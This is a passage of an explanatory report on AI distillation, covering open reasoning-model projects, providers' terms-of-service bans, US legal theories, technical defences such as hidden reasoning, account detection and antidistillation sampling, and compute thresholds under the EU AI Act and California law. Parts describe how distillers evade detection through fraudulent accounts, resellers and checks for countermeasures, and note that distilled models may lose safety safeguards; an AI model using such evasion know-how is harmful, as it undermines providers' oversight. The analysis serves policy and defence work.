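| OpenThinker-7B | 114,000 | 29.3% | 44.1% |
| OpenThinker2-7B | about 1 million | 60.7% | 47.0% |
| OpenThinker3-7B | 1.2 million | 69.0% | 53.7% |

R1 generated the answers for the set of 114,000, and Alibaba's QwQ-32B generated those for the final set. OpenThinker3-7B, which a group of outsiders trained using only published models as teachers, averaged 55.3 over twelve tests, compared with 42.9 for the same-size model DeepSeek had distilled from R1.

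The final training was cheap. One pass over about 10 billion tokens takes about 4 × 10^20 FLOP for a 7-billion-parameter model. At 30% of an H100's rated speed, that is about 390 GPU-hours, or less than $1,000 at $2 an hour. Generating the answers takes about 6 × 10^20 FLOP and costs more per FLOP, because chips work less efficiently when they generate text. Even with several training passes, the two steps together probably cost thousands of dollars.

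Finding the recipe took a thousand experiments with 31,600 examples each, which add up to 26 times the size of the final dataset. Guha and colleagues say this kind of exploration is too expensive for many researchers. They published both the dataset and the findings so that other teams don't have to repeat the experiments.

QwQ-32B wrote the final reasoning traces, but the project also used smaller, closed OpenAI models to write some of the candidate questions and help select the best ones.

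### Olmo 3: reusing the data

The Allen Institute for AI, an American non-profit, reused this work in Olmo 3. Its team took all the maths questions in the final OpenThoughts dataset, added questions from other open collections, filtered them, and fine-tuned Olmo 3 on model-written reasoning traces.

Unlike the other two teams, the institute pre-trained its own base model. Training the 32-billion-parameter version took 56 days on 1,024 H100 chips, and *Olmo 3* puts the cost at $2.75 million. That figure excludes earlier research and a longer round of reinforcement learning that produced the improved Olmo 3.1. The base model took about 47 of the 56 days, and everything after it took nine. By the usual rule, the base model used about 1.1 × 10^24 FLOP, roughly a ninth of the EU's threshold.

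Olmo 3 also learned directly from closed models. For mid-training, the team had OpenAI's GPT-4.1 and o4-mini write reasoning traces for tasks such as debugging a program or working backwards from an answer to the problem. In small trial runs, one set of these traces raised a maths score by about 14 points and two coding scores by about 14 and 20. The institute publishes its training data, so anyone can train on those traces without an OpenAI account. The Gemini traces in s1 are available in the same way.

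After fine-tuning on reasoning traces, the 32-billion-parameter model scored within about two points of the final Olmo 3.1 model on several tests, including tests of general knowledge and basic coding. Further training, mainly reinforcement learning, led to larger gains on other tests. The score on AIME 2025 rose from 66.2% to 78.1%, and the score on IFBench, which tests how well a model follows precise instructions, rose from 37.0% to 68.1%.

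### How these students compare with models from 2026

| Model | Parameters (billions) | Teacher | AIME 2025 | GPQA Diamond |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| s1 | 32 | Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking | 26.7% | 56.6% |
| s1.1 | 32 | DeepSeek-R1 | 50.0% | 60.6% |
| OpenThinker3-7B | 7 | QwQ-32B | 53.3% | 53.7% |
| Olmo 3.1 Think | 32 | Several, including GPT-4.1 and o4-mini | 78.1% | 57.5% |

In July 2026 Thinking Machines compared six open-weight models and three closed ones. On GPQA Diamond, the open models scored between 86.7% and 91.1%, and the closed ones between 92.6% and 94.1%. The students in the table scored 26 to 33 points below the weakest of the nine. All nine scored above 94% on AIME 2026, but its problems differ from those behind the table's AIME column, so the scores are only roughly comparable. Newer models such as Kimi K3.1 Pro and Claude Fable 5.2 have come out since.

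The gap is probably wider on long practical tasks. The s1 and OpenThoughts students were trained to answer questions in maths, science and coding, whereas leading models of 2026 are also compared on repairing real software and operating tools over many steps. Some of the gap is due to age, since three of the four students started from Qwen2.5, a base model from 2024, and the same recipe would do better on a newer one. These projects show that a small team can cheaply add reasoning to an existing base model, but none of them produced a near-frontier model.

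### Inkling and Kimi K2.5

Thinking Machines, a well-funded developer, used the same kind of data to train Inkling, which it released on 15 July 2026. Inkling has 975 billion parameters and uses 41 billion of them for each token. Its model card says only that some of the training data was synthetic. The company's announcement says that after pre-training, the developers first fine-tuned Inkling on synthetic data from open-weight models "including Kimi K2.5", which Moonshot made.

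The company says this step took a small fraction of the compute and that most of the rest went into reinforcement learning, with more than 30 million attempts. Inkling's score on a set of reasoning tests rose throughout. The announcement doesn't report results for a version trained without the Kimi data, so it's unknown how much that data contributed.

| Test | Inkling | Kimi K2.5 | Kimi K2.6 |
|---|---|---|---|
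| AIME 2026 | 97.1% | 95.8% | 96.4% |
| GPQA Diamond | 87.2% | 87.9% | 91.1% |
| SWE-bench Verified (software repair) | 77.6% | 76.8% | 80.2% |
| Terminal-Bench 2.1 (command-line tasks) | 63.8% | 51.3% | 71.3% |

Inkling roughly matched K2.5 on three of these tests and clearly beat it on the fourth, but it trailed the newer K2.6 on all but AIME. The developers reported some of the scores, using different test software. Thinking Machines acknowledges that Inkling isn't the strongest model available, open or closed.

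A count based on training compute might include Thinking Machines. Inkling trained on 45 trillion tokens, so by the usual rule its pre-training took about 1.1 × 10^25 FLOP, just over the EU's threshold. The estimate is rough because the tokens include images, audio and video, but Thinking Machines clearly didn't use Kimi's outputs as a substitute for a large training run.

### From a closed model to a third party

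Suppose a Chinese developer trains a model on Claude's answers and publishes the weights, and an American startup then trains its own model on that model's outputs. Some of what the startup's model learns may come from Claude, even though the startup has never opened an Anthropic account or accepted Anthropic's terms, which forbid such training.

*America's Open-Model Paradox*, by the American venture capital firm Sequoia Capital, describes this chain and uses Inkling as the example. Sequoia argues that how much of Inkling came from Kimi matters less than the fact that a Western company had a legal way to learn from a Chinese model but not from GPT or Claude. That may be right as a complaint about the rules, but the amount matters a great deal for estimating the number of potential releasers.

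Nobody outside Moonshot knows how much Claude contributed to K2.5, and it is also unknown how much K2.5 contributed to Inkling. By February 2026 Anthropic had accused Moonshot of distilling Claude, but the most specific claims concern K3 and K3.1 Pro, which came out after Inkling.

If both contributions were modest, Inkling would have gained little from Claude through K2.5. As an invented example, suppose a fifth of K2.5's improvement after pre-training came from Claude, and a fifth of Inkling's came from K2.5. If the shares simply multiply, 4% of Inkling's improvement came from Claude. But they may not, because a small amount of imitation can make later reinforcement learning far more productive. For the same reason, the share of compute spent on a teacher's data is a poor measure of how much the data helped.

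Olmo 3's developers tested the effect of reasoning traces and instruction examples by running mid-training with and without them, keeping the number of tokens the same. Including them raised the base model's maths score from 43.1 to 48.7, its code score from 23.3 to 24.4 and its overall average from 48.8 to 50.7. Only part of this material came from closed models, so closed models probably contributed only part of these gains. The developers took these scores before fine-tuning and reinforcement learning, which could have widened or narrowed the difference.

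Each step in the chain also adds delay. If an open model trails the frontier by five months and a third party needs five more to learn from it and train its own model, that model will be ten months behind the frontier unless the third party adds improvements of its own. Inkling's position between K2.5 and K2.6 is consistent with such a delay.

On the other hand, once an open model is out, it is hard to stop other developers from learning from it. Sequoia Capital points out that the vulnerability is the supply of new releases. If Chinese developers stopped publishing their best models, Western companies could keep using the old ones but would gradually fall behind.

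### Is the strongest model the best teacher?

Lambert reports that the best teacher is often "a smaller, surprising model". The chain would matter more if the strongest model were always the best teacher, because every developer downstream would then depend on the latest closed model.

OpenThoughts provides the clearest evidence that a model's own test scores are a poor guide to how good a teacher it will be. R1 beats QwQ-32B by 8 points on GPQA Diamond and by 23 on JEEBench, a set of Indian university entrance problems. Yet students taught by QwQ-32B averaged 1.9 points higher than R1's when the questions were about code, and 2.6 points higher when they were about maths. The choice of teacher still matters, as students taught by a third model, Microsoft's Phi-4-reasoning-plus, averaged 11 to 13 points below R1's.

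This result comes from only one student model, and it belongs to the same Qwen family as QwQ-32B, which may have made that teacher's reasoning easier to imitate. R1 was also the better teacher in some cases. Students trained on its answers to maths questions scored 14.9 on code, compared with 10.9 for those trained on QwQ-32B's.

The evidence from s1 is mixed. R1 produced a better student than Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking did, but it was also the stronger model, scoring 79.8% on AIME 2024 to Gemini's 60.0%. Muennighoff and colleagues also tried Claude 3.7 as a teacher and got a worse student than with R1, but they published no scores. *Olmo 3* gives a contrary example. Its developers think their 7-billion-parameter model trails Qwen 3 on knowledge mainly because Alibaba distilled its small models from its largest one.

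Lambert uses his observation to argue against the charge of "distillation washing", the idea that open models mostly pass on what their developers took from closed ones. If an open model is often the better teacher, a developer may not need Claude or GPT. He suggests that open models may be easier to learn from because people can modify and experiment with them.

This argument is fairly convincing for skills that open models already have, such as competition maths. Blocking access to closed models would do little to stop new developers from learning them. The argument is less convincing for skills in which closed models are far ahead, such as research-level physics, and Lambert makes an exception for these. One developer must first obtain a closed model's answers or develop the skill through its own reinforcement learning. If it then publishes the weights, everyone else can learn from its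 model instead.

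## Terms-of-service bans and technical barriers

OpenAI, Anthropic and Google all forbid customers from using their services to build competing models. The clauses are only about a sentence long and don't all cover the same things.

### What the contracts forbid

As of July 2026, OpenAI's terms for individual users bar them from using output "to develop models that compete with OpenAI", extracting output automatically, and bypassing rate limits. The *Europe Terms of Use* repeat the ban on using output to develop competing models. OpenAI's separate *Business Terms* allow for a "Permitted Exception" to this ban but make customers promise that their own users will obey it. They also prohibit "model extraction or stealing attacks" to the extent that applicable law lets a contract do so. OpenAI sells distillation as a service, as *Antidistillation Sampling* (Savani, Trockman and colleagues, 2025)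 notes, so it doesn't object to distillation as such.

Anthropic's *Commercial Terms* apply to companies that use Claude through the API. Unless Anthropic approves, they forbid customers to resell the service or use it to build a competing product, "including to train competing AI models". Separate terms cover people who use Claude through Anthropic's website.

Google's *Gemini API Additional Terms of Service* forbid customers from using the service to develop models that compete with it, or trying to extract or replicate its models. They also limit use of the API to regions where Google offers it. This wording dates from April 2025, but ConductAtlas' *Gemini API Terms of Service*, a summary on a site that tracks such contracts, still listed the ban in May 2026.

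OpenAI's clause restricts what people do with the output, so it covers a customer who saved answers for another purpose and later decided to train a model on them. Anthropic's and Google's clauses restrict the use of the service, which gives that customer more room to argue that the training is allowed. The meaning of "compete" is also unclear. A university that publishes a small research model offers a free alternative to GPT for some tasks, but few people would consider it a competitor.

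### People who never agreed to the terms

In *The Mirage of Artificial Intelligence Terms of Use Restrictions*, the most thorough legal analysis of these clauses, Henderson and Lemley (2024) point out that a contract binds only the people who agreed to it. Users post conversations online, and workers hired to write training examples sometimes paste in a model's answers without telling anyone. A developer that later downloads this text has not agreed to OpenAI's or Anthropic's terms.

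A California court applied similar reasoning in January 2024 in Meta's lawsuit against the data company Bright Data, which had collected posts from Facebook and Instagram. Meta's contract claim failed because Bright Data could reach the public pages without logging in.

The provider may have a claim against the user who first passed the text on, but Henderson and Lemley say that AI companies generally don't forbid users from sharing outputs. Even if a user broke the contract, suing an individual or a small business wouldn't stop the developer that trained on the text. To stop that developer, the provider needs a right that holds against everyone, such as copyright.

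### Copyright in machine-written text

In March 2023 the US Copyright Office said it would not register work that a machine produces without creative input from a human author. It compared a prompt to instructions given to a commissioned artist. When someone asks for a poem about copyright law in the style of Shakespeare, the machine determines the rhymes and the words.

OpenAI also assigns its rights in the output, "if any", to the user, and Anthropic does the same for users who comply with its terms. Anthropic might argue that a user who broke the terms never received the rights, but it would still have to show that it had any rights to assign. Henderson and Lemley conclude that a provider can't sue for infringement when somebody copies its model's answers.

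### Whether the contract holds against those who signed

In the United States, it takes little to make a website's terms binding. Most courts ask only that the site give users reasonable notice of the terms through a conspicuous link, and Anthropic makes people accept its terms before they can open an account. The harder question is whether federal copyright law overrides the clause. Contract law is mostly state law, and the Copyright Act cancels any state-law right that is equivalent to copyright. Lawyers call this preemption. Three decisions illustrate the disagreement among the courts:

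- In *ProCD v. Zeidenberg* (1996), the federal appeals court for the Seventh Circuit enforced a licence that barred commercial use of a database. It reasoned that a contract binds two parties whereas copyright binds everyone, so the two are not equivalent. Many courts follow this decision.
- In *ML Genius v. Google* (2022), the Second Circuit went the other way. Genius, a website where fans transcribe song lyrics, accused Google of copying its transcriptions in breach of its terms. Genius didn't own the lyrics, and the court held that its contract claim was really an attempt to control copying.
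- In *X Corp. v. Bright Data* (2024), a trial judge in California, William Alsup, rejected a similar claim over posts on the social network X, which belong to the users who wrote them. He said X was trying to create "its own private copyright system". Enforcing its terms would also have prevented Bright Data from relying on fair use, the rule that permits some copying without the owner's consent.

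Henderson and Lemley consider the Genius case almost identical to distillation, because in both a company uses a contract to control what others do with text it doesn't own. They expect the bans on competing models to be the least enforceable restrictions in AI companies' terms.

Henderson and Lemley's argument has two weak points. First, Google showed the copied lyrics to the public, while a distiller trains on the text and need not republish it. A provider could therefore argue that its clause restricts a use rather than copying. Henderson and Lemley accept that this kind of argument might save clauses against harmful uses such as impersonation. Second, they acknowledge that no court has decided whether preemption covers machine-written text. They think it does, because it already covers facts, which have no human author either. But a provider could cite a 2004 Eleventh Circuit decision,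 which held that a claim over ideas escaped preemption because ideas can't be copyrighted.

Competition law is another obstacle. A company may generally choose its customers, but courts are more suspicious when it deals only with those who promise not to compete. In March 2024 a California court refused to dismiss a suit alleging that LinkedIn gave companies that signed such promises better access to its data.

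Even so, Henderson and Lemley concede that a provider might win against someone who actually accepted the terms, especially in courts that follow *ProCD*. The provider would then have to calculate its losses, which would be hard for text it doesn't claim to own. If the customer used a false name or bought through a reseller, as Anthropic alleges of several Chinese developers, the provider would first have to prove who controlled the account.

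### Trade secrets and computer misuse

Trade secret law protects information that a company keeps confidential, but a model's outputs are not confidential because the provider sells them to anyone who pays. Federal and state law also allow reverse engineering, which means working out how a product functions by studying it. Courts disagree about whether a contract can forbid this, and Henderson and Lemley are unsure whether training on outputs counts as reverse engineering. Hidden reasoning traces seem more likely to qualify for protection because the provider withholds them, but a company accused of extracting them could argue that it had only studied a product it had paid to use.

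The main American law against hacking, the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, punishes people who enter a computer without authorisation or who "exceed authorized access". Courts used to apply the second phrase to people who merely broke a website's rules. In *Van Buren v. United States* (2021), the Supreme Court limited it to people who enter parts of a system that are closed to them. Since then, a paying customer who trains a model on another model's answers commits no computer crime by breaking the terms of service.

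Some scholars argue that getting past a model's built-in safeguards could still count as unauthorised access. Henderson and Lemley call this a stretch, since the user only asks questions and the model answers them. But they add that a provider would have a stronger and better-tested case against someone who bypassed its login system. This matters for the 2026 allegations, which came after their article and involve thousands of fraudulent accounts. Opening an account under a false name is less clearly hacking than breaking a password, but it is also very different from the open use of a public website, which most of their analysis assumes.

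Two other legal theories look even weaker. The law against bypassing digital locks protects copyrighted works, so a claim under it has the same problem as a copyright claim. The tort of trespass to chattels covers interference with someone's property, but since 2003 California's courts have required damage to the computer itself, and prompts don't damage a server.

### The enforcement record

At the end of 2024, Henderson and Lemley knew of no model developer that had gone to court to enforce its terms. The usual penalty was a suspended account. In 2023, Meta sent takedown notices to websites hosting unofficial copies of its Llama model, but gave up as the copies spread and some recipients contested the notices. In September 2024, OpenAI threatened to ban users who probed the hidden reasoning of a new model. This record fits Lambert's remark that no provider acted against the academics and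 small open-model developers who trained on its outputs.

Henderson and Lemley suggest that the companies are reluctant to sue because they fear the precedent. The companies themselves collect text from websites whose terms may forbid it, and a ruling that such terms are binding could be used against them. Google, for example, has not sued the companies that reportedly scrape YouTube against its rules. Losing a case would also hurt them, because it would show everyone that the ban can't be enforced. Legal fees can't be the main reason, since these are some of the world's richest companies.

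The accusations of 2026 led to tougher measures, but mostly outside the courts. In February, Anthropic listed its responses as better detection, stricter account checks, sharing information with other companies and authorities, and work on making Claude's answers less useful for training, but did not list a lawsuit. OpenAI stopped the users involved in the campaign it linked to Moonshot.

The September advisory by the NSA, CISA and FBI describes the Chinese campaigns as violations of the companies' terms of use. It recommends that American developers detect suspicious activity, subtly alter the answers their models give to suspected distillers, and compare records with cloud platforms and resellers. The advisory isn't binding and doesn't punish the companies it names. The limits on chip sales that the US government announced in November affect the accused developers' hardware supply, but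 they don't make it illegal to train on an American model's answers.

The terms can change behaviour without a court case. According to a news report that Henderson and Lemley cite, a prominent researcher left Google because it had trained a model on ChatGPT's outputs. Google denied doing so, and he soon returned. A large American company also has good reason to avoid a long lawsuit even if it would probably win. The ban therefore restrains cautious firms within reach of American courts much more than it does a developer abroad that already uses false names.

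### The objection that AI companies did the same

OpenAI, Anthropic and Google trained their models on enormous amounts of other people's writing, mostly without asking. Henderson and Lemley see "a certain hypocrisy" in companies calling this fair use while forbidding others to train on their models' outputs.

In court, the companies argue that training is fair use because a model learns from text without replacing it. When the *New York Times* sued OpenAI over answers that reproduced its articles, OpenAI called such copying highly anomalous and said it came from deceptive prompts that broke its terms of use. The fair use argument seems to protect a distiller at least as well, since a student model also learns from its teacher's text and rarely needs to repeat it. If anything, the distiller has a stronger legal position, because newspaper articles are copyrighted and a model's answers probably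 aren't.

The companies can still argue that most web pages are open to all, whereas the accused developers allegedly used false accounts to buy a service that its owner had refused to sell them. This distinction is fair, but it concerns how the developers got the answers and would not justify a ban on training with answers found on the open web. A distilled model also competes directly with its teacher, but authors and publishers say the same about models trained on their work.

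Anthropic makes a different argument, based on safety. It says distillation is legitimate when a company makes smaller versions of its own models, but that an illicitly distilled model is unlikely to keep the safeguards that prevent its use for cyberattacks or biological weapons. Savani and colleagues likewise say that distilled models often don't inherit safe behaviour. This is a concern whoever owns the text. But it applies to any capable model without safeguards, including one trained without a teacher, so it supports rules about dangerous models better than a ban on competitors.

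Henderson and Lemley advise developers to rely less on contracts and more on technical measures.

### Hiding the reasoning

A provider can withhold a model's reasoning trace or show only a summary, which removes the most useful training material. A team trying to repeat the s1 experiment on a newer closed model would find that material much harder to get.

Hiding reasoning is an imperfect barrier, since outside researchers have recovered it from several companies' models. Anthropic has built a detector for requests meant to draw out reasoning for use as training data.

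Hiding a model's reasoning to prevent distillation also makes the model less useful to honest customers. Someone using it to check a contract or a proof can't see where the reasoning went wrong, and researchers who study how models reason have less data.

### Detecting unusual use

A single request for a careful data analysis looks harmless. Anthropic says the sign of a distillation campaign is tens of thousands of similar requests from hundreds of coordinated accounts, all aimed at the same skill. Anthropic also saw shared payment methods and synchronised timing in DeepSeek's case. The NSA, CISA and FBI advise companies to look for new accounts that immediately use their maximum allowance, and for individual subscriptions with as much traffic as a large business.

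A ban is more useful the earlier it comes, because the developer keeps any answers it has already collected. Anthropic says it found MiniMax's campaign before MiniMax released the model it was training, so detection could still limit the damage.

Distillers are rare among a provider's customers, so it is hard to catch them without also flagging many honest customers. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 25,000 of 10 million accounts belong to distillers, and that a detector catches 90% of them while wrongly flagging 1% of the other accounts. It flags 22,500 distillers' accounts and 99,750 honest ones, so more than four in five flagged accounts are honest. If evidence linking accounts to one another cuts the false-positive rate to 0.01%, and the detector still catches 90% of distillers, it wrongly flags only about 1,000 accounts, and 96% of flagged accounts belong to distillers. That is a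 good reason to look at groups of accounts, but doing so requires the provider to examine more of its customers' data, some of it confidential.

The best evidence that detection works is the steep fall in harvested data that Anthropic reported in October. The true fall may be smaller, because Anthropic can count only the traffic it recognises. The developers also reportedly moved to OpenAI's models, which would mean that the total they harvested across all models fell much less. Anthropic now shares technical indicators with other AI developers and cloud companies, which should make such a move harder.

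### Checking who the customer is

Anthropic has tightened its checks on the educational, security-research and startup accounts that distillers most often abused. The checks make false accounts harder to open. This also makes bans more effective, because banned users can't replace their accounts as easily.

The scale of the reselling business limits what bans and technical barriers can achieve. Anthropic found one network that ran more than 20,000 fraudulent accounts at once and replaced those it lost. It mixed requests from distillers with those of unrelated customers. A provider that sells through cloud platforms and resellers also depends on their checks, because it may never deal with the final user. Stricter checks would also slow down legitimate students and small firms and require them to hand over more personal information.

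### Altering the answers

The agencies advise altering answers because a distiller may waste its money if the training data it collects is slightly spoiled. Anthropic says it is developing safeguards that have a similar aim and would not make the service worse for honest customers.

Savani and colleagues published an algorithm called antidistillation sampling, which is meant to let providers show full reasoning traces without helping competitors. At each step, the algorithm makes the provider's model, the teacher, more likely to choose tokens that would make a student model trained on them perform worse. The provider doesn't know which student a distiller will use, so it tests the effect on a small model of its own, called the proxy.

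1. Choose a task to protect, such as solving maths problems, and measure the proxy's error on it. Compute the gradient g of that error, which is the direction in which changing the proxy's weights makes it worse fastest.
2. Save a second copy of the proxy with its weights moved a tiny distance ε in that direction. This copy is slightly worse at the task.
3. Before the teacher writes each token, run both copies on the text so far. Give every possible next token x the score

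   Δ(x) = [ln p(x; worse copy) − ln p(x; original)] / ε

   The score is positive for tokens that the worse copy favours.
4. Choose the next token with a probability proportional to

   exp(ln p_teacher(x) / τ + λ · Δ(x))

Here τ is the temperature, and λ sets how strongly the scores count. With λ at zero, the teacher writes normally.

Training the proxy on token x moves its weights in the direction that makes x more likely. To a first approximation, this changes the proxy's error in proportion to the inner product of that direction and g. The same inner product gives the change in the log-probability of x when the weights move along g, so measuring that change in step 3 also estimates the harm. Computing the harm directly would take a separate gradient for every token in the vocabulary, but running the two copies scores them all at once.

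For example, suppose the teacher gives three tokens probabilities of 70%, 25% and 5%, and λ · Δ is −0.5, 0.5 and 1 for those tokens. At a temperature of 1, the adjusted probabilities are about 44%, 42% and 14%. The first token is still the most likely, but only slightly more likely than the second.

The extra computation is modest for a large teacher. Savani and colleagues ran a 3-billion-parameter proxy twice for every token from a 7-billion-parameter teacher, which added about 86% to the teacher's computation. The same proxy would add about 16% for a teacher that uses 37 billion parameters per token, as R1 does.

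### What antidistillation sampling achieved

The teacher in the experiments was the 7-billion-parameter model that DeepSeek had distilled from R1. The student was a 3-billion-parameter version of Meta's Llama, and the proxy came from Alibaba's Qwen family. The team tested them on GSM8K, a set of school-level word problems, and on MATH, a harder set. Because the student and the proxy came from different families, the result suggests the provider doesn't need to guess the student's design.

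For comparison, the team also degraded the teacher's text by raising the sampling temperature. This brought the student below its pre-distillation accuracy only once the teacher's accuracy had fallen to 20%, whereas antidistillation sampling achieved the same with the teacher at 70%. *What Does It Mean to Break a Distillation Defense?* (2026) summarises the trade-off on GSM8K as a loss of about 40% in the student's accuracy for a 20% drop in the teacher's.

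A paying customer would notice a drop of that size. Savani and colleagues print sample traces that show the problem. At a setting where the teacher scored 82%, its reasoning on a question about saving for a wallet was readable, with a few stray words. At 71%, it repeated "fiber" and said its job was to provide a kind of web request before correctly solving a problem about painting sales. At 28%, most of the reasoning was gibberish in English and Chinese.

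The team also ran a control that shuffled the scores among the tokens and flipped some of their signs, which destroys the information about harm but disturbs the text just as much. They call this a strong baseline, so part of the damage to the student may come from the disturbance itself. The experiments cover only maths and small models. A provider would also have to choose in advance which skills to protect.

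The NSA, CISA and FBI say that the Chinese companies already check the answers they collect for signs of countermeasures. *Distillation Defenses Easily Break After Reinforcement Learning* (2026) tested antidistillation sampling on small Qwen models and reports that such defences fail.

A provider would probably alter answers only for accounts it suspects, but doing this to an honest customer is more harmful than suspending the account. In the detection example above, a provider using the less accurate detector would give worse answers to almost 100,000 honest customers, who would not know about it. They could at least appeal a suspension, but they may rely on a subtly wrong calculation.

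### Keeping the best model off the market

A provider can also refuse to sell access to its best model, or offer it only to a few customers it knows well. If the provider waits six months to sell access, a distiller starts at least six months behind.

Withholding its best model costs a provider revenue and keeps the model from honest users as well as distillers. It may also protect less than it seems to, because developers often use their best model to train the ones they sell, as Lambert believes Anthropic did with Claude Sonnet. A competitor that trains on the smaller model's answers then gets some of what that model learned from the larger one.

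### Resold conversations

All of these barriers are weak against a reseller that saves its customers' ordinary conversations and sells them. The requests come from real people with real questions, so they don't look like a distillation campaign. Altering the answers would mostly harm these customers. Checking identities may reveal that an account belongs to a reseller, but not who later buys the conversations. Anthropic's ban on reselling its service binds the reseller, but the developer that buys the conversations may not have agreed to any terms.

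If Anthropic is right about SenseTime and MiniMax, this already happens. A developer that buys such records can't choose the questions, so it may have to pay for a lot of text it doesn't need. But it gets a realistic sample of what people ask for, which is hard to invent.

Hiding a model's reasoning still helps against resellers, because they can save only the visible output. It helps less when the model works as a programming assistant, because the customer's computer has to run each command and return the result. The reseller's record therefore contains many of the intermediate steps even without the hidden reasoning.

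## How compute thresholds treat distilled models

Contracts and technical barriers are meant to stop a developer from training on a rival's outputs. Laws on frontier AI mostly apply to models whose training compute exceeds a threshold, regardless of where the models' abilities came from. Whether a distilled model exceeds the threshold depends partly on which computing operations the law includes in the total.

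A study for the European Commission's research centre, *Training Compute Thresholds – Key Considerations for the EU AI Act* by Erben, Negele and colleagues (2025), identifies three computing costs behind machine-written training data: training the model that writes it, running that model, and training the new model on the result. A law could use any of three counts:

- A student-only count covers the training of the new model.
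- A data-inclusive count adds the cost of running the teacher to write the data.
- A teacher-inclusive count also adds the teacher's own training.

### The European Union

The EU's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk if its cumulative training compute exceeds 10^25 FLOP. The provider must then evaluate the model, reduce its risks, report serious incidents and keep it secure. According to a recital (an explanatory passage at the front of the Act), the total includes compute used to improve the model before deployment, through activities "such as pre-training, synthetic data generation and fine-tuning".

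An annex to the European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) explains how to do the sum. For a distilled model, the main rules are these:

- Training the student on the teacher's answers counts, as does any other computation that updates its weights.
- If the developer started from existing weights, the compute behind those weights counts too. The total for DeepSeek's 32-billion-parameter student therefore includes Alibaba's pre-training of the base model.
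- The compute used to write synthetic data counts if the data isn't publicly accessible. This includes discarded data, so a developer that generates 100 samples and trains on the best 10 must count all 100.
- The compute used to write publicly accessible synthetic data doesn't count, because such data may be indistinguishable from other public text.
- The compute used to train "parent model(s) used in distillation" doesn't count.

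The EU uses a data-inclusive count with an exception for public data. The count leaves out the compute used to train the teacher model, whoever owns it. The annex doesn't specify who must have run the teacher, so on a plain reading a developer that trained on Claude's answers would have to count the compute Anthropic used to generate them. The developer would struggle to do this because Anthropic doesn't publish the size of its models. Erben and colleagues point out that a developer can't measure compute on hardware it has no access to, such as the chips behind a closed model's API.

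The Commission says it will base its enforcement of the Act on the guidelines, although they aren't binding and only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively. The Commission has been able to impose fines since August 2026, and Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* reports that its AI Office sent the first formal requests to model providers on 24 August. The amendments that took effect in July gave companies more time to comply with other parts of the Act, but Mondaq's *EU AI Act Amendments Enter Into Force* (2026) notes that they did not delay the rules for general-purpose models.

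The annex treats fine-tuning another model very differently from training on its answers. A developer that fine-tunes R1 has to count all of R1's training compute, about 4 × 10^24 FLOP by Epoch AI's estimate. If it trains its own base model on R1's answers instead, the only R1 compute it counts is what was used to generate those answers, which for DeepSeek's student model was at most 1.8 × 10^22 FLOP. If somebody else has already published the answers, as the OpenThoughts team did, it doesn't count the compute used to generate them. A developer close to the threshold could reduce its total by publishing its own synthetic data, although competitors could then use the data too.

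Another test determines whether a company that modifies someone else's model takes on a provider's duties. According to Slaughter and May's *Long awaited GPAI guidelines published ahead of 2 August deadline*, the modification must significantly change the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. The Commission treats the use of more than a third of the original model's training compute as an indication of such a change. For DeepSeek's student, a third would be about 1.2 × 10^24 FLOP, nearly 500 times what the fine-tuning took. The s1 team almost doubled a model's score on a maths competition with about a millionth of the base model's compute. Distillation can therefore change a model's capabilities substantially while using far less compute than the one-third threshold.

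### Designation and the review of the threshold

*European Commission publishes guidelines on obligations for general purpose AI models* (Technology's Legal Edge, 2025) describes two exceptions to the 10^25 FLOP threshold. A provider whose model exceeds it can try to show that the model's capabilities don't make it a systemic risk. The Commission can also designate a model below the threshold as a systemic risk, based on criteria that include benchmark results and how widely people use the model.

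A distilled model could qualify on either ground, but the Commission would have to notice it and assess it individually. If the developer has already published the weights, designation can place duties on the developer but can't recall the copies.

The Commission can also revise the threshold or add benchmarks through secondary legislation, as Freshfields' *EU AI Act unpacked 27* explains. LexisNexis' *EU Commission sets 2026 priorities for AI Act secondary legislation* (2026) reports that an internal Commission note listed a review of the compute threshold as a priority for the year and the criteria for systemic risk as de-prioritised. If the Commission kept to that plan, it was more likely to change the threshold than to develop other ways of identifying risky models.

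Erben and colleagues recommend raising the threshold to 10^26 FLOP. They think the current one catches too many older models that probably pose no systemic risk, and they want regulators to focus on the 10 to 20 most advanced models. They accept that smaller models can become dangerous as training grows more efficient, but say the Commission can designate such models. With a threshold of 10^26, even more distilled models would fall below it, and the Commission would have to rely on designation to cover them.

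### Which kinds of distillation should count

Erben and colleagues would also draw the line between counted and uncounted compute differently. They would count any computation that either directly updates the final model's weights or creates training inputs that depend on the model's current state.

Erben and colleagues treat a stored set of a teacher model's answers like a dataset written by people, because any developer can reuse it, and they leave out the compute used to produce it. They do count the compute used to run a teacher that supplies probabilities during the student's training, which is distillation in the strict sense. By the same logic, on-policy distillation would count, because the teacher scores text that the student has just written. The result is somewhat perverse for closed models. An outsider who trains on a closed model's text counts none of the teacher's compute, while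 a developer that uses the probabilities of its own model or an open-weight one counts it.

They leave the text out because an auditor can't easily tell whether a dataset contains machine-written text, or which model wrote it. One public dataset they mention, UltraFeedback, used 17 models, many of them closed and with undisclosed compute. They also don't want a rule that treats companies generating their own data differently from those that buy it. The Commission's rule comes close to doing that, because a company that runs its own teacher can calculate the compute used and a buyer usually can't. But the recital mentions synthetic data generation, so the Commission could hardly leave it out.

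The study also proposes that developers need not track operations in detail if those operations together use less than 20% of the total compute, unless the regulator asks them to. For DeepSeek, generating the data and fine-tuning on it took about 0.6% as much compute as pre-training.

Erben and colleagues acknowledge that small amounts of compute can matter. They give the example of Tülu 405B, an open model whose developers trained it to prefer better-rated answers. That training took about 5 × 10^20 FLOP, compared with 4 × 10^25 for the original model, and raised the average score on a set of tests from 58.2 to 61.2. The overall gain was marginal, but Erben and colleagues warn that such techniques can significantly improve particular skills, perhaps including dangerous ones.

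### California and New York

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) took effect in January 2026. According to the text reproduced by Counsel Stack, the law defines a frontier model as a general-purpose model trained with more than 10^26 operations. That total includes the original training run and any later fine-tuning, reinforcement learning or other material modification that "the developer applies to a preceding foundation model".

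Suppose a company pre-trains a model with 8 × 10^25 FLOP and later adds 3 × 10^25 FLOP of reinforcement learning. The finished model is over the threshold, although neither stage would be on its own. Counting later training makes hardly any difference for a distilled model, because fine-tuning on a teacher's answers takes so little compute. The definition doesn't mention synthetic data, teachers or distillation, so in effect it covers only the compute used to train the student.

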